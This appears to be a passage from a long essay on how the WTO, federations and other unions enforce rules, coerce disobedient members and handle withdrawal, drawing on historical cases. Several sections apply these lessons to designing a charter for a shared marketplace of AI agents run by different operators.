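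The loser gets a reasonable time to change its policy, normally no more than 15 months. If it doesn't, the two sides can agree on compensation, such as lower duties on other goods. Otherwise the winner may ask to retaliate, and if the two sides disagree about how much retaliation is allowed, arbitrators set a limit equal to the harm. Harm from before the deadline doesn't count toward that limit, so a member that breaks a rule for years and then complies on time faces no retaliation.

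A penalty equal to the victim's loss may be too small to deter a member that gains more than the victim loses. Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes defended penalties of this size in 2002, arguing that they let a government out of a promise that has become too burdensome to keep. John Jackson, a trade lawyer whose proposals helped shape the WTO, argued that a ruling creates a duty to comply and that retaliation is only a temporary means of pressure.

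### Antigua's $21 million

In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, complained to the WTO about American laws that kept foreign gambling websites from serving Americans. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the United States had promised to open its market to gambling services. Protecting public morals could justify a ban, but an American statute appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races, so the United States had not shown that it treated foreign companies equally. The United States missed its 2006 deadline to comply, and Antigua asked to retaliate.

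Antigua put its losses at $3.4 billion a year. The US trade representative's office objected that this was more than three times the size of Antigua's economy. The United States suggested $500,000, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank. In December 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year. Most of them assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only horse-race betting to foreign companies, so they counted only Antigua's losses in that market.

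Antigua would have found it hard to impose even $21 million in penalties. A tariff on American goods would have raised prices for Antiguans, who bought far more from the United States than they sold to it. The Jamaica Observer (2016) puts the American surplus in goods at $1.892 billion from 2004 to 2014, or about $172 million a year. American exporters sold well over a trillion dollars' worth abroad each year and would hardly have noticed losing sales to Antigua.

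The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend its protection of American intellectual property instead. Antigua could, for example, have let a local website sell American films without paying the studios, and the Cato Institute expected Hollywood to start lobbying to end the gambling restrictions. But Antigua had not used this right by the time Crawford reviewed the case in *The Online Gambling Conflict* (2014). American officials had warned that using it would drive away foreign investors, and selling copies abroad could have broken copyright law in the buyers' countries.

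The European Union had a much stronger position in a dispute over American tax breaks for exporters, which the WTO had found to be illegal subsidies. In 2002 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to about $4 billion a year. In March 2004 it put an extra 5% duty on a long list of American goods, set to rise by one percentage point each month. Congress repealed the tax breaks that October, and new tax cuts for manufacturers in the same law made the repeal easier.

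Retaliation can also produce only a partial change. The Byrd Amendment, an American law of 2000, gave the money from certain import duties to the companies that had requested those duties. Several members, including the EU and Canada, began retaliating in 2005. Congress repealed the law in February 2006 but still allowed payments from duties on goods imported before October 2007. The EU was still raising the case in 2017, while the United States maintained that it had done everything required (*U.S. Statements at the September 29, 2017, DSB Meeting*).

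### How often do members comply?

Bruce Wilson, a former director of the WTO's legal affairs division, found in a 2007 review that nearly every losing member had said it would comply and that most had already done so. This record probably makes the system look better than it is, because a small country that expects little from winning may never complain. The economist Chad Bown found that in disputes from 1973 to 1998, accused members opened their markets more when the complainant was better able to retaliate. His result fits the difference between Antigua's experience and the EU's.

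Some rulings have gone unimplemented for decades. The agenda for October 27, 2026 listed eight, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026). In 2000 a panel found that American copyright law wrongly let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. The United States has filed regular status reports on the case ever since, and the report put to members in July 2026 was addendum 247, according to the EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026). The EU's reports on its approval of genetically modified crops had reached addendum 210 by then.

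### How one member stopped the appeals

The WTO's founders applied reverse consensus to rulings but kept ordinary consensus for appointing Appellate Body judges, who serve four-year terms. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge, and from mid-2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. The terms of two of the last three judges ended on December 10, 2019. The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case, so it has been unable to hear one since.

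The American complaints have some merit, because automatic adoption makes judicial mistakes hard to correct. Under GATT, a member could block a ruling it thought wrong. At the WTO, three quarters of the members can adopt a different interpretation, but they have never done so. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry (METI), lists the main American objections: the judges missed their 90-day deadline, stayed on cases after their terms had ended, gave opinions on questions they did not need to answer, and wanted panels to treat their past rulings as precedent. Most seriously, the United States argues, they created obligations that members had never accepted.

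Its best example is probably "zeroing". To decide whether a foreign company is selling abroad below its home price, officials compare many sales with that price. When a sale was above the home price, American officials counted the difference as zero, so it could not offset the cheaper sales, which raised duties. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the practice, even though the anti-dumping agreement requires panels to accept any permissible reading of an ambiguous clause.

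Defenders of the court reply that negotiators often left clauses vague because they could not agree, so judges had to settle the meaning. Other members also tried to meet the American objections. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision covering the deadline, unnecessary opinions, precedent and overreach. METI reports that a great majority supported it, but the United States refused because nobody had explained why the judges had departed from the rules. Even if its complaints were justified, blocking appointments also took appeals away from members whose disputes did not involve the United States.

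### Appeals into the void

A panel's ruling can't be adopted until any appeal is over. With nobody to hear appeals, a losing member can block a ruling indefinitely by appealing, which restores the veto that losers had under GATT. The United States did this in a dispute with India within days of the court's closure. Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. appeals WTO dispute to non-functioning Appellate Body* notes that the appeal kept India from retaliating.

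METI counts 26 such appeals by the end of March 2025, two of which the parties later settled. Another seven, filed before the closure, were also stuck. Members also brought fewer disputes, with 105 requests for consultations from 2015 to 2019 and 38 in the next five years. Settlements and withdrawals rose from 11 to 20 over the same periods, so some members still ended their disputes.

In January 2026 a WTO panel ruled for China against American clean-energy tax credits that gave a bonus for using American materials. The United States had not disputed that the credits broke the rules, arguing only that they protected public morals. It appealed in February (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). At a meeting that same week, it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Other members have also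 used the tactic of appealing to a body that cannot hear the case, including Indonesia, which did so in 2022 after a ruling on its nickel exports.

In April 2020, the EU and other WTO members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under a WTO rule that lets parties agree to binding arbitration. Participants promise to send appeals in disputes with one another to three arbitrators from a pool of ten. In September 2026, Cambodia became the 62nd WTO member to join, and the group now covers 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Participants include the EU, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, India or Indonesia.

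The MPIA had decided only two appeals by March 2026, as Manila Bulletin's *Philippines backs dispute system revival as WTO falters* (2026) reports. That number understates its effect, since a member that cannot avoid a panel's ruling by appealing has more reason to settle or accept the ruling. But the MPIA cannot bind members that have not joined, and its participants still appoint arbitrators by consensus, according to International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *MPIA Update* (2025).

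Members look unlikely to repair the original court soon. The WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 ended without a general declaration or agreement on its main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). The chair's summary, quoted by Third World Network, put off work on dispute settlement until "conditions are ripe". The WTO (2026) reported that the wider reform talks in October covered four subjects, which did not include dispute settlement. Members have discussed it separately in information sessions. On November 24, 132 members proposed filling the court's vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again.

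### Retaliation among agents

WTO members can enforce their charter without a central force, but this works best for members whose trade others cannot easily replace. The same inequality could appear in the shared marketplace. Suppose company A's excess queries slow down company B and cost it $2,000 a month. The adjudicator could let B withhold services of equal value, perhaps by closing its database to A's agents. But if A can buy the data elsewhere, the penalty would do A little harm, and B would lose a customer.

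Mexico proposed in 2002 that a WTO member unable to use its right to retaliate could transfer it to another member. Under such a rule, B could sell its right to retaliate against A to a supplier that A depends on. If members posted deposits, as in AgentCity, the adjudicator could compensate B from A's deposit, and B would not have to harm itself by retaliating. The charter would then rely on whoever holds the deposits as well as on its members.

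If the agents themselves are the members, they could retaliate within seconds. An agent that mistook an ordinary delay for a breach could set off thousands of penalties and counter-penalties before a person noticed. The WTO requires members to get a ruling and a fixed limit on the penalty before they retaliate, so this requirement would be even more useful among agents.

The charter also has to specify what happens to a ruling when nobody can hear an appeal. The marketplace could let an appeal suspend a ruling for 48 hours, after which the ruling would become final unless the appeal panel had changed it. An operator that blocked appointments to the panel would lose its chance to appeal, and the rulings against it would still take effect.

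## What can a federation do to a member that refuses to comply?

The WTO leaves punishment to its members because it has no means of punishing them itself. A federation usually has money, courts and troops, so it can compel a member government to obey, which lawyers call federal coercion. It needs to do this less often than a confederation would, because most of its laws apply directly to individuals. But it may still need to when a governor blocks a court order or a regional parliament declares independence.

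### The clause Madison set aside

The Virginia Plan, the draft the Convention of 1787 started from, would have let the national legislature use force against any state that failed in its duties. James Madison, who did much to shape the plan, had favored such a power for years. In 1781 he proposed letting Congress use the army and navy against states that ignored its requisitions.

On May 31, 1787, two days after the Convention received the plan, Madison asked the delegates to postpone the clause. He had come to doubt that force was practical, just or effective when used against people collectively. Using it on a state "would look more like a declaration of war, than an infliction of punishment", and the state would probably consider itself free of every earlier agreement. The delegates agreed to the postponement without objection. The final Constitution lets Congress call out the militia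 to execute federal law and suppress insurrections, so the federal government uses force against whoever obstructs the law.

Many later charters did give the center powers over member governments, ranging from fines to war.

### Fines and frozen funds

Since 1993 the European Court of Justice has been able to fine a member state that ignores its judgments. Bódog (2026), in *Még idén megállapodna Magyar Péter a napi 1 millió eurós uniós kényszerítő*, traces Hungary's fine to a 2017 measure in which Viktor Orbán's government told police throughout the country to push foreigners without legal status into Serbia, without examining their circumstances or allowing an appeal. The court ruled against Hungary in December 2020, but the practice continued. In June 2024 the court imposed a fine of €200 million, plus €1 million for every day until Hungary complied.

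Hungary did not pay the two penalties, so the European Commission deducted them from the country's EU funds. Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel* (2026) put the cost at more than 300 billion forints by June 2026. By early December the penalties came to about €1.1 billion.

The EU also withheld much larger sums. Under a 2020 regulation, it can suspend funding when breaches of the rule of law put its budget at risk. The Commission proposes the measure and the Council, where the member governments sit, decides by a qualified majority. One friendly government therefore cannot block the measure, although it can block the suspension of a member's voting rights. In December 2022 the Council froze about €6.3 billion in funds for Hungary over corruption risks there.

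Orbán's government made some concessions but never enough to recover this money, and about €2 billion of it expired. In April 2026 voters replaced Orbán with Péter Magyar, who had campaigned on getting the funds back. Magyar's government amended more than 100 laws. In September the Commission proposed ending the freeze, which gave the Council a month to decide (The Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress* (2026)). The Council released €4.2 billion in October (Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026)). In November the Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for a separate €10 billion payment (Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026)).

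Hungary's daily fine was still accruing on December 2. Magyar wants to keep strict border controls, while the Commission insists that Hungary comply fully with the court's rulings, according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026). Financial pressure worked slowly, and perhaps mostly through Hungarian voters, who also had other reasons to remove Orbán. It would work less well on a member that received little money from the center.

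The center can also misuse its control over money. In December 2023, the Commission released about €10 billion of other frozen funds to Hungary the day before a summit where Orbán could veto EU decisions on Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had carried out the required court reforms, but the European Parliament sued the Commission over the release.

### Troops to carry out a court order

In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not segregate public schools by race. The school board of Little Rock, Arkansas, planned to start complying in September 1957, when nine Black students would enter Central High School. Governor Orval Faubus sent the Arkansas National Guard, the state's part-time military force, to keep them out. A federal judge ordered him to stop, and he withdrew the Guard. When the students entered the school on September 23, a mob gathered and the police escorted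 them out for their safety.

President Dwight Eisenhower ordered the crowd to disperse. The next day he sent about 1,000 paratroopers and put the Arkansas National Guard under federal command, so the soldiers who had blocked the students now answered to him. On September 25 troops escorted the students into the school. Arkansas kept its governor, legislature and courts throughout, and the soldiers acted only against people who obstructed the court's order. This was much closer to what Madison wanted than an attack on the state itself would have been.

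The school board then asked to postpone desegregation for two and a half years because of the unrest. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously refused, reasoning that state officials had caused much of the disorder and could not use it to deny the students their rights. Faubus and the legislature had claimed that the 1954 ruling did not bind Arkansas, which had not been a party to that case. The justices replied that the Court's interpretation of the Constitution binds every state official.

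Faubus responded by closing the city's public high schools for a year. Troops could protect students entering a school, but they could not make Arkansas keep it open. The schools reopened in August 1959, after a federal court struck down the law he had used and voters removed three segregationists from the school board.

### Taking over a member's government

Spain's regions have their own parliaments and wide powers, though the country does not call itself a federation. Article 155 of the Spanish constitution applies when a region breaches its legal obligations or seriously harms the national interest. The national government must first ask the region's president to comply. If that fails, it can take the measures necessary to compel the region once an absolute majority of the Senate approves.

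On October 1, 2017, Catalonia's government held an independence referendum that the Constitutional Court had suspended. Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy formally asked the Catalan president, Carles Puigdemont, whether he had declared independence, and gave him until October 19 to comply with the law. On October 27, the Catalan parliament voted for independence. The same day, the Senate approved Rajoy's measures against the Catalan government by 214 votes to 47, but dropped his plan to control Catalonia's public broadcaster. Rajoy then dismissed Puigdemont and his ministers, dissolved the Catalan parliament and called an election for December.

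Parties that favored independence won a majority again, and the takeover ended in June 2018 when their new government took office. In 2019 the Constitutional Court upheld nearly all of the measures. Rajoy's party had a majority in the Senate, so the Senate's approval was a weaker check than it looks, but the main opposition party also voted for the measures.

### War

In 1847, Switzerland was a confederation under an 1815 treaty that prohibited separate alliances that harmed other cantons. Seven conservative Catholic cantons had formed a defensive league, the Sonderbund, after armed radicals tried to overthrow the government of Lucerne. In July 1847 a majority in the Diet, the cantons' common assembly, ordered the league to dissolve. When the seven cantons refused, the Diet sent an army against them in November.

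General Guillaume-Henri Dufour commanded about 100,000 men and told them to spare civilians and the wounded. The war lasted less than four weeks and killed around 100 people. The defeated cantons had to pay for the war, and liberals took power in several of them during the occupation. But the constitution of 1848, which made Switzerland a federation, gave the defeated cantons the same rights as the others.

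Hamilton had expected a war against members to destroy a union, but the Swiss Diet's 1847 war against the Sonderbund, a league of member cantons, led to a stronger union. The circumstances were unusually favorable. The Diet had the larger army, and it won before Austria and the other powers that sympathized with the league could intervene.

### Prussia, 1932

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president use armed force to make a state perform its legal duties. It also let him take emergency measures when public order was in serious danger. The Reichstag, the national parliament, could cancel the measures afterwards.

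Prussia had about three fifths of Germany's people and the country's largest police force. Its Social Democrat-led government had lost its majority in April 1932 and stayed on as a caretaker. On July 17, fighting during a Nazi march through Altona, then a Prussian city, left 18 people dead. Three days later the conservative chancellor, Franz von Papen, used a decree from President Paul von Hindenburg to remove the Prussian ministers, claiming they could not keep order, and took charge of Prussia himself. Hindenburg had dissolved the Reichstag in June, so it could not cancel the decree.

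The ministers went to court instead of resisting. In October the constitutional court in Leipzig found that Prussia had not breached its duties, but that the emergency power still allowed Papen to run the state temporarily. The ministers kept their titles and the right to represent Prussia in the upper house, but Papen kept control of the police and the administration. The court set no date for him to return that control. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his ally Hermann Göring took over Prussia's interior ministry, which controlled the police.

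### India's Article 356

Article 356 of India's constitution lets the national government take over a state whose government can no longer function according to the constitution. The state's governor, whom the national government appoints, usually reports the breakdown. Parliament must approve within two months, and each approval lasts six months, up to a total of three years. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, hoped nobody would ever use the article.

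By one widely quoted count, India's national government used its constitutional power to take over state governments 100 times from 1950 to March 1994. Some uses followed the collapse of a state government, but national governments also used the power against their rivals. In 1959 the national government removed a Communist government in Kerala that still had a majority in the state assembly. In 1977 the Janata Party, which had just defeated the Congress party nationally, dismissed nine Congress state governments on the grounds that they had lost the voters' confidence. Congress returned to power in 1980 and also dismissed nine state governments.

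India's Supreme Court limited the national government's power to take over a state in *S. R. Bommai v. Union of India* (1994). In 1989 the governor of Karnataka reported that the chief minister, S. R. Bommai, had lost his majority, and refused to let him disprove it with a vote. The judges held that courts could examine the grounds for a takeover, and that a vote in the assembly should normally settle whether a government had a majority. Until Parliament approved the takeover, the national government could suspend the assembly but not dissolve it, so a court could still restore the state's government.

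The same count gives 29 uses from 1995 to 2021, just over one a year. *Bommai* probably explains only part of the decline. Most national governments of the period depended on regional parties, which had good reason to oppose takeovers. In 1999 the national government ended its takeover of Bihar within weeks because it lacked a majority in the upper house. The courts' new power also mattered, and in 2016 the Supreme Court ordered the return of an ousted government in Arunachal Pradesh.

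### Rivers State, 2025

Governor Siminalayi Fubara of Nigeria's Rivers State had long been in conflict with the state assembly and with his predecessor, Nyesom Wike, a minister in President Bola Tinubu's government. On March 18, 2025, Tinubu declared an emergency in the state. Channels TV's *‘Win For Our Fledgling Democracy,’ Fagbemi Hails Supreme Court Ruling* reports that Tinubu suspended the governor, the deputy governor and the whole assembly for six months, and appointed a retired vice admiral to run the state. The officials returned to work on September 18.

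Nigeria's constitution allows "extraordinary measures" in an emergency but does not specify whether they include suspending elected officials. It also requires two thirds of each house of the National Assembly to approve the emergency. Oke, in *Supreme Court Draws Line on President’s Emergency Powers*, notes that the lower house reportedly approved the emergency by voice vote, so there is no count to show whether two thirds agreed.

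Eleven states governed by the opposition sued over the emergency in Rivers State. In December, three months after the emergency had ended, the Supreme Court struck out the case by six votes to one because the emergency had not applied in any of the states that sued. Rivers had the clearest claim but was not a party, and the president's appointee had run the state during the six-month emergency.

The majority added that emergency measures must be temporary, proportionate and aimed at restoring constitutional government. Channels TV reported that the court had upheld the power to suspend officials, but TheNigeriaLawyer notes that the majority's remarks on that power are not binding and that the court never ruled on the suspensions in Rivers. The dissenting judge argued that a president cannot suspend elected state officials at all. The opposition party, quoted in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2025),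 warned that presidents could use emergencies to push governors into the ruling party. Fubara joined the ruling party the same month, though this does not prove that the emergency was the reason.

### Limits on the power

In 1949, West Germany's founders kept a power to coerce states but drafted it more narrowly than Article 48. Article 37 of their constitution applies only when a state fails to perform its legal duties, so disorder alone is not enough. The national government also needs the consent of the Bundesrat, a chamber of state governments, which know that the same measure could later be used on them. A state can challenge the measure in the Constitutional Court. No government has ever used Article 37, partly because German states generally obey court rulings, so nobody knows how well it would work in a serious conflict.

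| | Trigger | Approval | Time limit | Court review | Return of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1932 | Breach of duty, or danger to public order | None; no parliament was sitting | None | After three months, with little effect | Never |
| India before 1994 | Breakdown of constitutional government | Parliament, within two months | Six months, renewable up to three years | Very limited | Usually after an election |
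| Catalonia, 2017 | Breach of duty, or serious harm to the national interest | Senate, beforehand | Until a new Catalan government took office | Upheld in 2019 | After an election |
| Rivers State, 2025 | Serious threats, including to public order | Two thirds of each house | Six months | No ruling on the suspensions | To the same officials |

Rivers had most of these safeguards on paper, so how they are worded and who applies them matter as much as whether they exist. The limits on a power to take over a member therefore need to be drafted as carefully as the power itself. Requiring approval restrains the center when the approving body can realistically refuse, as India's upper house could in 1999. Court review helps when the removed government can bring the case itself and the court can reinstate it in time.

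### Shutting down an operator's agents

If company A keeps breaking the shared marketplace's query limit, the marketplace could fine A, suspend the credentials of the offending agents, or shut down all 40 of A's agents. A fine is easiest to collect if the marketplace already holds A's deposit, as the EU held money due to Hungary. But A may pay the fine and continue if the extra queries earn more than the fine costs. Suspending the offending agents stops the breach and leaves the rest of A's business alone, much as Eisenhower's troops left Arkansas's government in place.

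A full shutdown is closer to taking over a state. It would stop agents that had followed the rules, and A's customers would lose orders in progress. The charter could allow it only if narrower suspensions had failed and A's agents stayed over the limit for three hours after a warning. Agents can do a lot of damage while a panel deliberates, so the marketplace might have to act before the panel decides. The shutdown could then end after 24 hours unless a panel chosen by the operators approved it, and after a week unless the operators renewed it.

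Company A would need a way to appeal that did not depend on the agents or accounts the marketplace had shut down. Otherwise it would be much like Rivers, whose elected government lost its powers just when it had most reason to sue. If the agents were the members, an agent that was no longer running could not appeal, so the charter would have to let its owner or an appointed representative appeal for it. The marketplace would also have to preserve each agent's memory and unfinished tasks until the appeal was over, for the same reason that *Bommai* kept state assemblies from being dissolved too early.

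## May members leave, and can they be expelled?

A union that fines a disobedient member or takes over its government assumes the member will stay. Some members quit instead, and occasionally a union expels one. Rules about leaving also affect members that never leave, because a member that can leave can threaten the others with doing so.

Few national constitutions let a region secede, meaning leave to form its own state. *From Catalonia to California* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2019) compared 190 countries as of 2014. It found that 127 constitutions did not address secession, 57 banned it, often only by declaring the country indivisible, and five allowed it.

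### The United States: silence, then a ban

The US Constitution does not mention secession. As *Why Can't We Take Secession Seriously?* (2023) points out, it also leaves open whether the states or a single people made the union, so in the 1860s both sides had to argue from its structure and history. FindLaw's *Does the Constitution Permit the Blue States to Secede?* outlines the dispute. Abraham Lincoln argued that even if the union were only a contract, one party could violate it but all would have to agree to end it. Secessionists compared the Constitution to a treaty, which they thought a sovereign state could renounce alone. The fate of the Articles of Confederation also supported their case. The Articles had called their union perpetual, yet the Constitution replaced it as soon as nine of the thirteen states had ratified.

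Eleven states left the Union in 1860 and 1861, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. In 1869, the Supreme Court ruled on whether a state could legally leave. During the war, the Confederate government of Texas had sold US bonds to pay for supplies, and the postwar government sued to get them back. Only a state could bring such a case directly to the Supreme Court, and the buyers argued that Texas was no longer a state.

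In *Texas v. White*, the Court ruled by five votes to three that Texas had never stopped being a state. Chief Justice Salmon Chase reasoned that the Articles had made the union perpetual and the Constitution was meant to make it "more perfect", so leaving could hardly have become easier. He called the union "an indestructible Union, composed of indestructible States". He wrote that a state could leave only by revolution or with the other states' consent, but did not explain how they would give it.

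### Canada: a duty to negotiate

In October 1995, Quebec's voters rejected a proposal for sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%. The question referred to an offer of partnership with Canada, and critics thought many voters had not understood what they were voting on. The federal government then asked the Supreme Court whether Quebec could leave unilaterally.

In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec could not leave unilaterally, because more than a century of union had tied its people to other Canadians, who also had rights. But a vote to secede by "a clear majority on a clear question" would oblige Quebec and the rest of Canada to negotiate the terms of departure and the rights of minorities, with no guaranteed result. The judges left it to politicians to decide what counted as clear and declined to supervise the political side of the talks.

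Both sides found something to like in the ruling. Quebec's separatist premier, Lucien Bouchard (1998), told Quebecers that the judges had confirmed what his movement had been saying for 30 years. The Government of Canada drew up the Clarity Act, which became law in 2000. It lets the House of Commons decide whether the question is clear before a referendum and whether the majority is clear afterwards. The act doesn't set a percentage for a clear majority. Quebec passed its own law the same year, declaring that half the votes plus one would be enough. The duty to negotiate therefore depends on a judgment that each side has claimed the right to make.

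### Leaving by right

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets any member leave after notifying the others. If the two sides have not agreed on terms within two years of the notice, membership ends unless all the remaining members agree to an extension.

The time limit on withdrawal talks favors the members that stay. Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, with 51.9% in favor, and gave notice in March 2017. It then needed an agreement more urgently than the other 27 members did, because leaving without one would disrupt far more of its trade than of theirs. The British Parliament rejected the proposed agreement three times, and the government had to ask for three extensions. Britain lawfully left on January 31, 2020, after agreeing to pay its share of commitments it had made as a member, which the government estimated at about £39 billion.

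Ethiopia's constitution goes further than most by giving every "nation, nationality and people" an unconditional right to secede (Article 39). Secession requires a two-thirds vote in the group's legislature, then a simple majority in a referendum that the federal government must hold within three years. Ginsburg and Versteeg trace the clause to the end of Ethiopia's civil war in 1991, when the victorious Tigrayan party believed that the Oromo, the largest ethnic group, would not join a transitional government without it. No group has used the right, which Ginsburg and Versteeg attribute more to authoritarian rule than to law. Tigray's leaders did not start the procedure even during their war with the federal government from 2020 to 2022.

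The Caribbean federation of St. Kitts and Nevis makes leaving harder. Nevis, the smaller island, may secede only if two thirds of its elected assembly members and two thirds of its voters agree. Its assembly approved secession unanimously in 1997, but in the referendum of August 1998 about 62% of voters were in favor, short of two thirds, so Nevis stayed. That share would have been more than enough under Ethiopia's rule, and it was larger than the share that voted for Britain to leave the European Union.

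### The United Nations: silence that helped

According to the news site Rappler, the UN Charter's drafters deliberately left out a withdrawal clause to discourage members from quitting to avoid their obligations. But in a separate declaration, they accepted that a member might leave in exceptional circumstances.

In January 1965, after its rival Malaysia took a seat on the Security Council, Indonesia announced that it was withdrawing from the UN "at this stage and under the present circumstances", as the United Nations' *Indonesia* records. UN officials at first left its flag and nameplate in place, but in March they treated it as having withdrawn. After President Sukarno lost power, the new government announced by telegram in September 1966 that it would resume full cooperation.

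If Indonesia had really left the UN, it would have had to apply again, and a permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed its application. The UN decided instead that Indonesia had only stopped cooperating for a while, and Indonesia's representatives took their seats in the General Assembly nine days after the telegram. A precise exit clause would have made this harder to arrange. The US Constitution's silence on secession had no such benefit, partly because much more was at stake and the central government had an army to hold the union together.

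### Does a right to leave invite blackmail?

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of how leaving affects an organization. Unhappy members can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). Departures show managers that something is wrong, but they can also remove the people most likely to fix it. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about service switched to trucks, so the railway lost its most effective critics, and public money covered its losses. The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, since managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave.

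Sunstein (1991), in *Constitutionalism and Secession*, argued against including a right to secede in constitutions, warning of "blackmail, strategic behavior, and exploitation". A region with such a right could threaten to leave whenever it lost a vote, which would give it something close to a veto. Other regions would do the same, and ordinary disagreements over taxes or language would turn into disputes about whether the country should exist.

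The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied that a constitution can make the right to secede hard to use. He compared it to the right to amend the US Constitution, which requires large majorities in Congress and among the states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on secession. Nevis's two-thirds rule similarly prevents a narrow and perhaps temporary majority from breaking up the federation, but it also allowed 38% of the island's voters to overrule the other 62%.

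Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025) argue instead, in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*, that some unions could not form without a right to leave. In their model, two states produce more together than apart. Each year one state is in charge and proposes how to divide what they produce. The other can accept, or refuse and cause a deadlock that hurts both.

Suppose each state produces 10 a year alone, the two produce 30 together, and a deadlock leaves each with 6. The state in charge can offer the other state 6 and keep 24. If the larger state is in charge nine years out of ten, the smaller one averages only 7.8 a year. It would do better alone, so it never joins, and the larger state also gets only 10.

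Now suppose both states have a right to leave at a one-time cost of 1, and value next year's income at 90% of this year's. When the larger state is in charge, it has to offer about 8.5 to stop the smaller one from leaving. The smaller state then averages slightly more than 10 and joins, while the larger one averages almost 20. The cost of leaving has to be low, because at a cost of 2 the smaller state averages slightly less than 10 and refuses to join.

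In this model, the threat to leave protects a member that would otherwise be exploited. Sunstein was more worried about members that use the threat to exploit others, and an exit clause gives both kinds of member the same right.

The evidence from real constitutions is also mixed. Ginsburg and Versteeg found that countries with a right to secede were more likely to break up, but with less violence. Explicit bans were associated with weaker support for secession. Silence and vague bans seemed to be the worst choice, because separatist movements in those countries gained support and met violent resistance without succeeding more often. But only about ten countries have ever had a right to secede, and founders tend to grant it where a region already wants to leave, so the right may not have caused the breakups. The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia both had such a right, and Yugoslavia's breakup was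 extremely violent.

### A member that pays 30% of the budget

Suppose a union of eight members costs $100 million a year to run. The largest member pays $30 million and the other seven pay $10 million each. Membership is worth $35 million a year to the largest member and $15 million to each of the others, so each member gains $5 million. The largest member threatens to leave unless the others cut its contribution to $16 million.

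| | Largest member pays | Each other member pays | Largest member's net gain | Each other member's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $30m | $10m | $5m | $5m |
| It leaves | $0 | $14.3m | $0 | $0.7m |
| The others give in | $16m | $12m | $19m | $3m |

If the others believe the threat, they should give in, because a net gain of $3 million is better than $0.7 million. But the threat is a bluff, because the largest member would lose $5 million a year by leaving unless it had a better alternative. The others cannot see how much it values membership, and it has an incentive to understate this. A member that paid $2 million could make the same bluff, but its departure would cost the others so little that they could ignore it. How much a member can extract therefore depends on how much the others would lose without it, whatever the merits of its complaint.

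The example assumes the union's costs stay the same when the member leaves. If $30 million of the spending had served only that member, the others could cut it and lose nothing. A notice period also helps, because the member keeps paying while the others adjust.

A cap on contributions would reduce the problem at its source. The UN caps each member's share of its regular budget at 22%. A cap may not remove the problem, though. In 2000 the members lowered the UN's cap from 25% after the US Congress had withheld money and made payment conditional on a smaller share.

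### How often do states leave international organizations?

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) has the best data on withdrawals. It lists 387 from 1914 to 2022 across 534 organizations, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. The data come mainly from news reports, so they may omit departures from obscure bodies.

Their findings support the view that states use exit largely as a bargaining tool. States carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave come back. A state is more likely to withdraw when its preferences have moved away from those of other members, or when its power is declining and it expects to have less influence later. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates countries pay each other to deliver foreign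 mail. It won lower costs and canceled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended.

States are no more likely to leave organizations with strong enforcement than other organizations. This is encouraging for anyone drafting a strict charter, although states that dislike strict rules may never have joined such organizations.

One departure seldom leads to others, but a powerful state's departure can. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more states left by 2017. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, casts doubt on the idea that withdrawals generally cause organizations to dissolve, and the 2026 paper finds a higher risk only when founding members leave. An exit that harms the departing state may even discourage others, as Britain's exit from the European Union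 seems to have done.

The League of Nations lost several of its most powerful members. Its Covenant let a member leave after two years' notice, provided it had fulfilled all its obligations. Brazil and Spain both gave notice in 1926 when they failed to get permanent seats on the League's Council. Brazil left, but Spain changed its mind before its notice ended. Japan and Germany gave notice in 1933 and Italy in 1937. The League had no means of holding a departing member to its obligations, so the notice period did little to restrain them. Italy invaded Albania, another member, while its notice was running, and Japan kept the Pacific islands it governed on the League's behalf.

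The United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization on January 22, 2026, a year after giving notice. When it joined in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw provided it paid what it owed, but it left about $260 million unpaid. The organization had already adapted by cutting its planned two-year budget by about a fifth and raising its members' dues.

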